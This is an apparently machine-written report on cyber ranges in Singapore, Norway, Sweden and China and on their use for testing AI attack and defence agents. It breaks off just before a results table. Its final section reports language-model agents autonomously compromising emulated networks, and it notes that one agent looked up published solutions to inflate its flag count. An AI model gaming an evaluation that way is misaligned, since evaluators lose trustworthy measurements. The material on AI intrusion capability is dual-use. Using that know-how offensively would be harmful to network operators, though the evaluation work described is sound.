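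The DIS and CSA organise the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX), which uses both the civilian and military facilities. In 2024 the blue teams defended seven office networks with matching testbeds for power, water, gas, 5G, an airport, a railway and a cloud service. A red team from several government bodies tried to cut the power and stop the trains. MINDEF's *Over 200 Participants Tackle Cyber Threats at Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2024* (2024) reports that the cloud testbed included working AI models, so that defenders could learn how attackers might compromise them.

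According to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025), CIDeX 2025 had more than 250 participants and covered all 11 sectors that Singapore classes as critical. iTrust and NCL supported it. The participating organisations were Singaporean bodies or local branches, but foreign companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and the industrial security firm Dragos, advised on the attacks and helped train the defenders. An AI company might gain more access to CIDeX as a technical partner of this kind than by asking to compete.

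### Have the authorities tested AI agents on any of these?

For CIDeX 2025, CyTEC developed an AI tool that suggested routes an attacker might take, which human planners then refined into scenarios. It has also tried AI agents in digital forensics, where they look for anomalies and automate repetitive parts of an investigation. MINDEF reports that this saves defenders time but gives no measurements.

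The 2026 exercise went much further. *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026) describes defenders facing hundreds of AI agents "capable of" taking control of a simulated network within hours. If CSA helped to organise the exercise, as in previous years, the agency has already used AI intrusion agents on a range, though the purpose was to test the defenders. The organisers do not appear to have published which models the agents used, how often they succeeded or which facility hosted the network. Kong's description also does not show how the agents performed against trained defenders.

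There is no public sign that Singapore's AI safety institute has tested agents at NCL, iTrust or CyTEC. The government's most visible work on testing agents is for ordinary businesses. In October 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecoms, released a starter kit that checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Such checks could show a company whether its own agent misbehaves, but they would not measure whether an agent can break into a network or damage a water plant.

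The authorities have a growing reason to measure that. After an AI agent hacked an Australian government system in June 2026, at least three members of Singapore's parliament asked how the government was assessing such risks (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). A week later the government announced a cybersecurity strategy that relies on the "best available" AI models for defence (CNA, *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models*, 2026). CSA would need a way to compare those models, and NCL already has the machines to do it.

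## How do Norway and Sweden run ranges from universities and research institutes?

A university runs the Norwegian Cyber Range, and another runs Finland's RGCE. In Sweden, two research institutes run ranges. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) runs CRATE, and RISE, which works with industry and the public sector, runs a range that offers tests and courses. The Norwegian and Swedish ranges have all received public money, but they differ considerably in how easily outsiders can use them or read about the results.

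### The laboratory in Gjøvik

Prime Minister Erna Solberg opened the Norwegian Cyber Range in September 2018, according to NTNU, the university that hosts it on its Gjøvik campus. Much of the range had not been built yet. In 2019 its developers had three years in total to produce a working prototype, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Practising cyber security gets easier*.

The range is national mainly because the government treats it as such. Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU has a training arena for handling cyber attacks* (2022) reports that it was one of the measures in Norway's 2019 cybersecurity strategy. The Center for Cyber and Information Security (CCIS) at NTNU hosts the range. NTNU's *Center for Cyber and Information Security (CCIS)* describes the center as a public-private and civil-military partnership with more than 80 members in Norway and abroad. The Norwegian Armed Forces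 have also cooperated on the range.

NTNU designed the range for exercises at three levels. At the "community" level, leaders decide how to keep the country going without electricity or a mobile network. At the "digital value chain" level, exercises trace how a failure in one part of a network affects the others. People attack and defend emulated machines only at the "infrastructure" level, so that is the only level where an AI intrusion agent could work.

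The machines run in a private cloud based on OpenStack. Organisers describe an exercise in a scenario language, and software turns the description into networks, planted weaknesses, background traffic and automated opponents. Torseth (2022), in *Norwegian Cyber Range*, a slide presentation, gives three examples:

| Exercise | Machines | Length | Participants | Time to design and set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
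| Penetration test | 75 | 48 hours | 25 | One week |
| Attack and defence | 36 | 48 hours | 25 | One day |
| Red team against blue team | More than 400 | 28 days | 84 | A few hours |

The largest exercise took the least time to set up, probably because the software gave every group a copy of the same network. The setup time of a few hours may also leave out work that the organisers had already done for earlier scenarios. Virág and colleagues estimate that writing a good training scenario takes weeks or months.

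In 2022 the team was developing a new version of the language with TalTech, CR14 and the Estonian defence ministry, the partners in Estonia's Open Cyber Range. That project produced open-source software, but the cooperation was difficult. EEA Grants records that the partners needed clearer responsibilities from the start and that useful feedback came late.

### Students, town halls and ministries

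Many of the range's exercises focus on crisis management and involve little or no hacking. In October 2021, students played the staff of a large organisation under attack. People from the county governor's office, the Armed Forces, NTNU and a hospital played the security police, the press and the organisations affected. The exercise was a trial run for exercises with real organisations the following year.

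Norwegian municipalities had good reason to take part after January 2021, when ransomware (malware that encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment) paralysed the municipality of Østre Toten, including its health records, payroll and schools. NTNU researchers interviewed staff from four municipalities a year after they had practised on the range. Norwegian SciTech News' *Why municipalities need to conduct more cybersecurity exercises* (2026) reports that the municipalities had corrected their plans and had a more realistic idea of which systems were critical. Two had created new roles to coordinate IT staff with crisis managers.

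Changes that lasted a year are better evidence than trainees' opinions after Crossed Swords. But the sample is small, the researchers are from the university that runs the exercises, and they did not compare the participating municipalities with others that had not taken part.

Public institutions have also used the range. Torseth lists online discussion exercises with several national agencies and an exercise for universities, planned for September 2022 with Sikt, a public service provider for education and research. In October 2025, NORCICS, a research centre linked to NTNU, held a tabletop exercise there.

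After a denial-of-service attack hit Norway's public login services in autumn 2026, NTNU researcher Georgios Spathoulas said demand for realistic test platforms had risen considerably, according to Forskning.no's *Dataangrep blir stadig vanligere* (2026). Several European countries are now connecting their ranges, and a thousand people will receive training, according to the article's headline. NTNU's *CYBERUNITY* describes a project with a related aim, a federation of European ranges that work together and are more open.

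In 2022, CCIS members could book trial days from May, while outsiders had to wait until autumn for exercises of one or two days. NTNU also offers researchers access to the range's infrastructure but gives no price or procedure. A foreign group would probably do best to propose a joint study with a researcher in Gjøvik.

### How an execution plan works

Exercises on the range need skilled attackers and defenders as opponents, but such people are scarce. Human teams also differ in their tactics, so two classes that take the same exercise may face quite different opposition. In their peer-reviewed 2022 paper, *Use of Cyber Attack and defense agents in Cyber Ranges*, Yamin and Katt use software agents for both roles. Both work at NTNU, and Katt coordinated the creation of the range.

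Each agent follows an "execution plan", a tree with three levels. The top level contains a goal, which the designer divides into smaller goals. The middle level contains yes-or-no questions, and the bottom level contains commands. For the top and bottom levels, the designer marks whether the agent must complete every branch or only one.

A plan to take over a machine might run like this:

1. The goal has two parts, reconnaissance and exploitation, and the agent must complete both.
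2. The agent checks whether the designer has given it a target. If so, it checks whether it can reach that target.
3. If it has no target, it checks whether it has a network connection and can use it to look for neighbouring machines.
4. It scans what it has found, using the method in its instructions or a default one.
5. It adds the results to its record of the environment, which was empty at the start.
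6. If the record now includes a service for which the designer has prepared an attack, the agent launches that attack.
7. If the attack works, the agent carries out a fixed series of follow-up actions. The controlling software logs each command and its result.

The plan is "fulfilled" if all the necessary commands succeed and "impractical" if one fails. It is "not fulfilled" if the agent lacks the information or resources to reach any command at all.

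Designers can check a plan before running it by writing it as facts and rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. Given that John is Harry's father and Harry is Larry's father, plus a rule about grandfathers, Datalog can work out that John is Larry's grandfather. It can likewise work out whether the listed actions are enough to reach a goal and what information is missing. The check covers only what the designer has written down, so it cannot show that an attack will work on the actual machine.

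The defence agent's plan is shorter. It watches the Windows security log for events that match a list of known attacks. If it finds one, it applies the listed response, such as stopping a malicious program. If it has no specific response, it uses a general one, such as closing a port. Organisers can shorten the list for beginners or lengthen it for experts. The agent runs on the machine it protects, without a central controller, because an attacker who captured a controller could switch off every defender.

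### 101 people against the agents

Yamin and Katt tested the agents on 101 people in three exercises. In one, 84 students in 17 groups investigated networks after an intrusion. Human teams had broken into 15 of the networks and the attack agent into two. In each of those two networks, the agent had to compromise four of the 11 machines, make failed attempts on three and leave four alone.

The agent finished in about 10 minutes. Teams of five students took around 50 hours on a similar network, and most teams compromised at least four machines. The difference in time is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because the agent received its targets and attack methods in advance, while the students had to find the weaknesses and write a report.

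Students who investigated the agent's traces found all four compromised machines, the follow-up activity on them and the three failed attempts. According to the paper, they did not realise that a program had left the evidence. But only two networks contained the agent's traces, and Yamin and Katt did not consider timing. An experienced investigator might well notice that an entire intrusion took place within 10 minutes.

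The defence agent protected only one of two machines with the same weaknesses. Students earned extra points for altering a file on the protected machine but did not know about the agent.

| Exercise | Groups | Took over the unprotected machine | Took over the protected machine | Altered the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National team qualifier, 48 hours | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethical hacking course, two weeks | 17 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
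| Total | 22 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

Half the groups took over the unprotected machine, but only 14% took over the protected one. The three groups that took over the protected machine all used a weakness missing from the agent's list. So the agent can block attacks its designers expected, which is enough for an exercise, but this was a modest test of defence.

A survey of 15 students gives one reason for caution, because a team that failed on a planned attack concluded that it was a "rabbit hole" and moved on. If the defence agent caused the failure, the students took it for a dead end rather than an opponent.

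Yamin and Katt consider the defence agent unsuitable for real networks because it may close a port without weighing the consequences. Attackers can also disguise their commands so that they don't match the agent's list of attack patterns. Yamin and Katt credit the agent with the ability to learn, one of six abilities listed by a NATO research group, but this means little more than adding a new pattern to the agent's list.

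### Scripted agents and language models

An agent built on a language model gets a goal and works out its own steps. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), the operators gave an attacking agent a short message with a login, the networks to attack and the areas that were off limits. An agent that follows an execution plan doesn't need to be told what is off limits, because it can choose only among the actions in the plan. A language model agent isn't restricted in this way, so the range itself has to enforce the limits.

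A scripted agent cannot invent an attack, but it behaves in nearly the same way every time, which makes it a useful opponent for testing AI. A laboratory could put the same scripted defender in every sandbox and rule out the defence as the cause of any difference between two AI attackers. A defender built on a language model would be more realistic but less predictable. One in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used a 30-minute head start to launch several parallel agents, search old logs and block routes through the network.

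Yamin and Katt have since turned to language models too, though for writing scenarios. *ScenarioForge* (2026), which cites that work, found that a smaller open-weight model designed networks within its system as well as a leading commercial-grade one did. A closed range could therefore generate scenarios without sending data out.

### CRATE, a range for exercises that also serves research

*Visualization Of Cyber Threats*, a student thesis, calls CRATE (Cyber Range and Training Environment) "Sweden's cyber range". The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) paid for most of it because the agency wanted a place for exercises and courses, according to FOI's *Workshop*, an invitation to Swedish researchers from around 2015.

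FOI's researchers also published journal papers on experiments they ran on the range. They measured how well vulnerability scanners work and compared ratings of a system's weaknesses with the results of actual attacks. They tested a program that predicts an attacker's routes and studied how much a system administrator contributes to intrusion detection. A range suits such work because the researchers control the network and can determine its actual weaknesses, which is rarely possible in a working company.

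Experiments of this kind need attacks that a researcher can repeat exactly. In 2016, Hannes Holm and Teodor Sommestad, who wrote several of the studies, published a tool called SVED ("scanning, vulnerabilities, exploits and detection"). Yamin and Katt cite it when they argue that training needs repeatable attack steps. SVED is therefore closer to their attack agent than to an AI that chooses its own route, and would be more useful for testing a detector than for measuring an AI intruder's capability.

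FOI believed that researchers elsewhere could make more use of CRATE. The Swedish Research Council funded an inquiry into demand. Strong support could have led the council to make CRATE a national research infrastructure, with money to open the range to researchers in Sweden. The plan did not mention researchers abroad, and it is unclear whether it was carried out.

### The RISE range in Kista

RISE opened its range in 2019 in Kista, a technology district of Stockholm, for companies and public bodies that cannot afford their own. A customer brings a system or has RISE build a copy, then trains staff on it or lets RISE-approved hackers look for flaws. RISE also helps customers with product certification and new EU security rules. Its courses include sessions for board members and training for software developers, according to *RISE Cyber Range*, a project summary by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation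 agency.

The range suits product tests better than experiments on a large network. RISE does not give the number of machines or describe its software. In RISE's *Cyber range strengthens Swedish cybersecurity competence*, Shahid Raza, who led the work there, suggests testing an AI by letting it control the digital twin of a self-driving system before it goes on the road. Testing an AI that attacks networks would be different, and a laboratory would have to agree the terms with RISE.

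### What the host decides

**Secrecy** depends on whose information a range holds. RISE promises its customers confidentiality and has a shielded inner room to keep details of their systems from leaking. The whole site has security of the grade used for critical infrastructure, according to CONCORDIA. FOI is a defence agency, yet it published experiments from CRATE. The Swedish Armed Forces have been more guarded about the separate range they planned in 2019. The Local's *How the Swedish army is preparing to defend against cyber attacks* (2019) reported that their head of cyber defence would not discuss the range's methods or scenarios.

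Publishing is part of a university's job. Yamin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analyzing Attack-Defense Scenarios for Cyber-Ranges* (2022), collects seven papers, and NTNU colleagues are still publishing on range design. *An Ontology-Based Framework for Cyber Range Representation* (Kampourakis, Takaronis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal vocabulary that would let software compare ranges. A research group that tested its agent at RISE would have less freedom to publish and should settle that right in the contract.

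Staffing affects how long a tool lasts. In 2019 about 25 students below doctoral level worked on the Norwegian range, alongside four doctoral students, three postdoctoral researchers and two professors. Most of these people leave within a few years, so anyone planning to use the scripted agents would need to find out who maintains them. RISE has a permanent core team of about 20, according to *Cyber Range* on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and can add specialists in areas such as transport and health.

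None of the three hosts appears to publish a price list, unlike iTrust in Singapore. NTNU presented its range as a way to make training cheaper for small and medium-sized organisations. RISE directs enquiries to a business developer, which suggests it quotes each customer individually. At FOI, the cost to an outside researcher would have depended on whether the Research Council paid.

The hosts also differ in what happens to their ranges when project money ends. Vinnova gave RISE 8 million kronor for a project that ran from September 2019 to December 2023. RISE then kept the range as a permanent facility and now offers it to students and researchers through Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre it founded with the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Armed Forces. The government promised the campus 25 million kronor for 2024 and 40 million a year from 2025, but this covers the whole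 campus, not just the range.

NTNU relies more on successive grants. In 2017, according to NTNU, research projects brought in 40 million Norwegian kroner, or 45% of the budget of the department behind the range. The Estonian project ended in 2024, and NORCICS's *News & Events* lists a June 2026 workshop on how to continue the centre. The university can keep the range for teaching, but support for outside users may depend on the next grant. A laboratory planning a multi-year test would need to know which project pays the staff and when it ends.

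## What are China's cyber ranges for, and who is behind them?

China uses its ranges to train defenders, test products, hold hacking contests and support military research. Leaked files suggest that one company also built a range for practising attacks on neighbouring countries. Provincial and city governments pay for many of the ranges, and a few private companies build them.

FOI and NTNU publish research about their own ranges, but much of the English-language writing about China's ranges comes from a small group of foreign analysts. Dakota Cary, now at the security company SentinelOne, wrote the main survey of the ranges, co-wrote the main study of hacking contests and commented on two leaks for journalists. When these sources agree, it may be partly because they rely on the same person.

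The claims also differ in strength. Documented claims have been published by a Chinese institution or company, or appear in leaked files that experts consider genuine. Inferred claims are conclusions that analysts have drawn from documented ones. Alleged claims are accusations that no open trial has tested.

### Ranges in 19 provinces

*Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them. Some provinces have more than one. The earliest national project Cary found was a 2010 collaboration between the Chinese Academy of Sciences and universities in Beijing, but he could not establish where that range was or what became of it.

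In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan that called for "AI security cyber ranges" and ranges to train the defenders of smart cities, whose traffic systems, cameras and other devices report to a central platform. At least six cities or regions have built ranges of this kind since 2016. Officials increasingly want digital twins of a city's actual network instead of generic models. Three months after the draft plan, a research institute under the ministry published criteria for judging industrial ranges. Cary could find only summaries, so it is unclear how strict or binding the criteria are.

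He examined five ranges with links to the military or the security services. The grades in the last column are based on the evidence in his survey.

| Range | Who is behind it | What people do there | Military or security link |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Big Data Cyber Range, Guiyang | Local government; later given national status by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Attack and defend industrial equipment, test products, earn certificates | Documented: the state body for defence industry praised its military-civil cooperation |
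| Guangcheng City, Chengdu | State-owned electronics companies and the regulator's provincial branch organise its contest | Compete for control of simulated power, transport and water systems | Documented: a company executive said military teams took part |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen | Research on industrial systems, smart cars and AI | Documented partnership with a military university; use by military hackers inferred |
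| Zhejiang Lab | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba | Research on industrial systems and software flaws | Documented: the same military university sits on a steering committee |
| Space range of CASIC, a state-owned defence company | CASIC | Attack space systems in a contest | Documented that CASIC supplies the military; military use of the range inferred |

The Guiyang range started as a local project and became a national one. Construction began in 2015, the range opened in 2016, and the regulator adopted it about two years later. More than 120 technology businesses have since moved into the area.

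Chengdu's annual contest, Peak Geek, attracted more than 30 teams in 2021 and lasted 32 hours. In his summary, Cary describes it as an attempt to replicate the multinational exercise Locked Shields. He infers this aim from an article that introduced Peak Geek in the context of Locked Shields, published by an outlet of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service.

### What Peng Cheng's partners prove

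Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in 2019 and issued contracts for an AI range within months. According to Cary, the laboratory had a supercomputer about half as fast as Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest, and used it to help train PanGu, a Chinese large language model. Like the graphics processors at Singapore's NCL, the supercomputer would let a tester run a model next to its targets.

The laboratory's listed partners include a national defence research laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Another is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Cary links to state hacking campaigns. Li Jianhua, a professor there, runs a laboratory with military ties that studies AI for attack and defence.

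Cary infers from these links that the PLA may use Peng Cheng to practise attacks. In one table he goes further and predicts that state hacking teams will "likely" use it. But the laboratory had 59 partners, including most of China's leading universities, and a partnership can cover anything from lasers to robotics. The partnerships show that the PLA could get access, but they do not show that it has rehearsed an operation there.

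Other evidence of military interest is more direct. In 2019 the industry ministry funded Guangzhou University and the PLA's Information Engineering University to develop a way to measure how well malware works on a range. In 2017 the branch of the PLA then responsible for cyber operations signed an agreement with CASIC and eight other institutions, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, to develop "new combat forces". Cary reads the agreement as a source of cyber recruits for the military.

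American assessments describe the ranges as part of a wider plan. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that the PLA can mobilise civilian computing resources. Recorded Future (2022), a threat intelligence company, lists ranges and hacking contests among the ways China develops its forces for network warfare. Both assess strategy and add little evidence about any particular range.

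### The companies that build them

Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company usually called Integrity Tech, is the leading builder of China's cyber ranges. It won a contract for a range at the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan, then sold ranges to cities and utility companies across the country. CyberPeace, based in Nanjing, is its main rival in running contests. EqualOcean's *CyberPeace China Raises CNY 135 Mn in Series B* reports that the company raised 135 million yuan in December 2020 from investors including 360 Group, another security company. Qi An Xin won the contract for Peng Cheng's AI range and works with Zhejiang Lab on industrial systems.

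Western governments accuse Integrity Tech of taking part in real attacks. According to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*, the state-sponsored group Flax Typhoon used infrastructure tied to the company against several victims between summer 2022 and autumn 2023. The United States sanctioned the company in January 2025, and the UK government (2025) froze its assets that December.

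In October 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced court-authorised seizures to shut hackers out of two tools, Microscan and FishHub. AsiaOne's *US announces effort to disrupt hacking infrastructure run by China's Integrity Tech* (2026) reports that seven internet domains were seized. Greig (2026), in *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon*, reports that Integrity Tech built Microscan to search networks for weaknesses, and that its targets included a power company in South Carolina and airports in Japan and Poland. FishHub helped hackers plant malware, including at about 20 universities in Taiwan. Greig also reports that the Ministry of State Security hired Integrity Tech.

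These remain allegations. The technical evidence is detailed, and six other countries contributed to the advisory issued with the seizures, but a court can authorise a seizure without hearing the accused.

China rejects the accusations. After the FBI director described Integrity Technology's alleged role in 2024, Chinese officials said that the United States and its allies had "jumped to an unwarranted conclusion", according to Reuters' *US issues cybersecurity sanctions against China's Integrity Technology* (2025). Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, responded to the British sanctions in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the UK's Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025). He said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, accused Britain of political manipulation and called China the biggest victim of cyberattacks. He did not discuss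 the evidence against either company.

None of these accusations concerns the ranges themselves. In their conference talk *Simulation Meets Reality*, Danowski and Benincasa note that three companies the United States has indicted or sanctioned provide range services: Integrity Tech, Sichuan Silence and i-SOON. The evidence on i-SOON is stronger than on the other two because its own files leaked in 2024. Experts who reviewed the files believed they were genuine and that i-SOON worked closely with the police ministry and the military, according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024).

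The overlap between range work and hacking is documented for i-SOON and alleged for Integrity Tech. That the range work helps the hacking is an inference, and a weak one without a comparison to companies that haven't been accused. China has a large market for range services, and many providers have faced no accusation. If most security companies there sell these services, it would be unsurprising that three accused companies do too.

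### Contests, recruiters and vulnerability rules

In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) identified 129 hacking contests in China since 2004, 54 of them annual. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into systems on a range to find a hidden piece of data that proves they succeeded. In some contests they also defend their own systems against the other teams.

Integrity Tech operates the ranges for at least 26 of the recurring contests, about half. These include civilian contests and contests run by security bodies, such as the Wangding Cup, which the police ministry sponsors, and the Qiang Wang Cup, which the PLA's Information Engineering University co-hosts. Cary and Benincasa suggest that attackers could use recordings from these ranges to refine their methods and learn how defenders respond, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how much, if at all, Integrity Tech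 benefits.

Some contests openly identify talent. The education ministry and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security founded the Information Security Ironman Triathlon in 2016. Teams that reached the 2024 semi-finals were to be added to a national database of cybersecurity talent, but Cary and Benincasa found few traces of the database, so it may never have worked as planned. The first edition sent 90 students to a three-month training camp and recommended some to employers in a trade association, which looks more like ordinary graduate recruitment. Cary and Benincasa found no formal recruitment scheme at the Qiang Wang Cup, though they thought it unlikely that the military would miss the opportunity to recruit there.

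The strangest case is the Zhujian Cup, held by Northwestern Polytechnical University on 30–31 December 2023 for 200 students from 29 universities. They had to complete a political background check and sign a secrecy pledge. They promised not to disrupt the systems they attacked, to help delete any data they took, and to remove the backdoors (hidden ways back in) they had installed. Cary and Benincasa found no company that had supplied a range and no participant who had described the event online.

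They suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, because nobody would need to clean up a range that the organisers could delete. They say they have no conclusive proof. The university, which is cleared for top secret work, may instead have used a private range with sensitive contents and a pledge written for other work. The public documents do not show which explanation is correct.

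A 2018 notice from China's internet regulator and police ministry requires contestants to report the vulnerabilities they find to "public security and other relevant departments" and to apply to the police before travelling to contests abroad. It also bans high-value prizes, though a leading contest, the Tianfu Cup, ignored this. Regulations in 2021 extended mandatory reporting to industry.

The reporting duty is documented, but the claim that Chinese agencies then use the flaws in attacks is inferred from who receives the reports. The rule also has limited relevance to ranges, because capture-the-flag contests normally use vulnerabilities that are already public. Undisclosed flaws appear mainly in contests where hackers break into current commercial products.

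### Expedition Cloud

The best evidence of a Chinese range built for attack comes from a leak. Malware infected a computer belonging to a developer at CyberPeace, and files from it ended up on an unprotected server. The blog NetAskari first described them in *Critical strike*. The files, some from 2021, include manuals, source code and a customer's requirements for a system called Expedition Cloud.

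The requirements specify a training environment for 300 users, with a library of templates for copying foreign networks. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* quotes the purpose as copying the networks of China's "main operational opponents in the South China Sea and Indochina directions". The copied sectors include electricity, energy transmission and transport. According to NetAskari, the customer wanted trainees to concentrate on equipment from Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper, all American makers of network or security products.

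An exercise on Expedition Cloud has two stages:

1. A reconnaissance group maps the copied network, noting its systems, exposed services and possible ways in.
2. An attack group uses the map to choose an entry point and a route to the objective, working from standard virtual machines loaded with tools.

The platform records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions throughout. Analysts can replay an attack and compare it with other teams' attempts on the same template.

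The system is also built for secrecy. It keeps its logs and tools on an internal network, and one-way devices control what passes from there to the outside. A separate relay server holds files for both sides to collect, so breaking into it should not give an attacker access to anything beyond it. Allar Vallaots, then chief operating officer of CR14, told The Record that people build a range this way when it is classified or holds operational tools. He concluded that its users were using it more for rehearsal than for training.

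The leak supports some claims better than others:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CyberPeace developed Expedition Cloud | Documented | Independent experts have high confidence in the files, though the company has not confirmed them |
| The customer was a Chinese state body | Inferred | Experts saw no plausible alternative, but the files contain no purchase order |
| The customer was the police ministry | Inferred, and disputed | NetAskari cites a police contact list and an old link between one address and Sichuan's police; The Record says the files do not identify the customer |
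| Hackers used it to prepare a real attack | Not shown | The files describe the platform, not a completed operation |

The two accounts also differ on whether the platform is only for attackers. The Record found no role for defenders, but a design diagram described by NetAskari includes "red/blue team confrontations", along with individual training and vulnerability research. The platform may be able to host ordinary exercises even though its customer cared mainly about attack.

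CyberPeace and the Chinese embassy in London did not answer The Record's questions. The article includes a general denial of hacking by Guo, but he was talking about the British sanctions, not Expedition Cloud.

### AI as a purpose and as a result

China's ranges have included AI in their plans for years. Peng Cheng has an AI range, and a publication from the Guiyang range mentions exercises for AI and the use of AI to plan network attacks, though Cary noted that it gave no details. He also found Chinese researchers using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search a map of a network's possible attack paths for one that defenders are unlikely to notice. This work is done in simulation, like the training half of *NASimEmu*.

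The Wangding Cup has a "robot hacking" event, in which programs find and exploit software flaws. It is modeled on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The event is the closest documented activity to a public test of AI attackers on a Chinese range. But Cary and Benincasa give no scores for it, and finding a flaw in one program is only part of an intrusion.

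Neither study gives a success rate for an AI attacker or defender, and both predate the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026. They are evidence of what Chinese institutions wanted AI to do on ranges, but not of how well current agents perform there.

Expedition Cloud's reusable templates and detailed logs may make it better suited to such tests than many ranges built for training. Cary and Vallaots both believe, based on its design, that the goal is to automate attacks and that the recordings serve to train AI. But the same recordings would also be useful for judging human teams, which is the use the files describe.

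### Can a foreign researcher get in?

Cary's survey mentions no arrangement for foreign users of the five ranges. The documented way for foreigners to take part is a PLA-backed contest on "mimic defence", a technique that varies systems unpredictably so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned. The contest attracted teams from Japan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States in its first two years. Cary and Benincasa found only Chinese teams in recent lists of top performers, though foreign teams may still enter without reaching the top places. JSChina's *40 teams participating in Qiangwang cyber mimic defense challenge* (2023), a Chinese report, describes 40 teams from "across the world" taking part that December.

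A researcher who entered a contest would have little control over the test, because the organisers choose the targets and rules. The range operator keeps the recordings, so a laboratory that entered an AI intrusion agent could give the operator a complete record of how the agent works. If the agent found an undisclosed flaw, the laboratory might have to report it to the police under the 2018 notice, depending on how the organisers applied the rule to foreigners.

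Foreign hackers who attend contests in China face other risks. Cary and Benincasa interviewed an American student who went to one such contest, Real World CTF. Two women, one of them on the contest staff, paid for his group's dinner and asked for his contact details. Cary and Benincasa interpret this as an approach by Chinese intelligence. Their account relies on his memory of the evening, and he deleted the phone number before any conversation developed.

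Sanctions can bar researchers from some ranges. Without a licence, Americans generally may not provide services to Integrity Tech or receive them from it, so an American would need legal advice before entering a contest on its ranges. The British asset freeze creates a similar problem for British institutions. Cary reports that many of Peng Cheng's corporate partners are on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A joint project with the laboratory could fall under these export controls even if the range itself were open.

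### What Chinese papers can teach

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Information Security Research*, which Cary summarises, Li Jianhua argues that a range should be able to recreate a target network quickly. He recommends separating the range's parts physically and logically so that operators can completely destroy sensitive information after use. He also wants AI to help defenders detect intrusions and assist with decisions during exercises. Expedition Cloud closely matches this advice, though this does not prove that its designers used the paper.

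Li's separation rule would also help a laboratory elsewhere that tests AI agents on copies of a real company's network. If each trial's logs and stolen data stay in one sealed part of the range, the laboratory can delete them without searching the whole system.

Contestants' write-ups are another source, and Cary and Benincasa's database links to many of them. A write-up usually explains a task's weakness and how the team exploited it, so a tester could rebuild the task on KYPO or a similar platform. The tester would have to change the task first, in case the model has memorised the write-up.

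## What have AI agents achieved on ranges so far?

AI agents have taken over emulated company networks without human help, including one that its builders had tried hard to secure. Most of these takeovers were on static ranges. Results against active defenders are much scarcer, and most come from single runs. The tests also show when a range has become too easy to compare strong models, because all of them beat it.

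### One attacker on three kinds of range

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, comes mainly from Alias Robotics, which makes the attacking agent, and CYBER RANGES, a Cyprus-based firm that sells the most realistic of the ranges used. The agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the result of its last command, plans the next step and issues another command, using standard security testing tools on its own machine. It starts with the address of an entry point but no map of the network or passwords for it. When it paused for instructions, an operator typed "continue" and gave no other help.

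The researchers used three kinds of range:

- **Hack The Box**, a commercial service where people practise hacking. Its laboratories are closed, so the researchers could not change them or record what happened inside.
- **MHBench**, an open-source set of scenarios with 2 to 30 machines each. It runs on OpenStack, as KYPO does.
- **CYBER RANGES**, whose customers include armed forces and governments. One scenario was a company network of about 20 machines. The other, a military intelligence exercise, had about 15 machines divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency.

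On the first two, the agent had to find hidden flags, as in a capture-the-flag contest. On the third, the researchers counted the machines it fully controlled.

| Range, without defenders | Best result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, 2 machines | 5 of 5 flags | 77 minutes |
| Hack The Box, 15 machines | 14 of 27 flags (52%) | About 8 hours |
| MHBench, eight scenarios | 67 of 164 flags (41%) | 1 hour each |
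| CYBER RANGES, company | 11 of the 13 machines it found | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| CYBER RANGES, military | 16 machines | About 48 hours over four days |

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, produced the first result, and its successor, Opus 4.6, produced the others. On MHBench, the agent captured every flag in four small and medium-sized scenarios, 28 of 55 in two larger ones, and apparently none in the remaining two. The military total exceeds 15 because it includes machines belonging to the exercise's fictional adversary.

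These are the best results, not averages. On the larger Hack The Box laboratory, eight of ten runs with Opus 4.5 ended early with at most one flag because connections or tools failed. Another run, with Opus 4.6, seemed to capture 19 flags, but the agent had looked up published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14.

On the two CYBER RANGES scenarios, the agent advanced mainly by using passwords that administrators had never changed or had reused. In the company scenario, it exploited no software flaws. The results are good evidence that an agent can patiently search a neglected network and connect what it finds, but weak evidence that it can defeat well-maintained software.

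### What changed when an agent defended

The researchers then turned some of these static ranges into dynamic ones by adding AI defenders. On MHBench they tried several arrangements, each for an hour, against an attacker using Opus 4.6:

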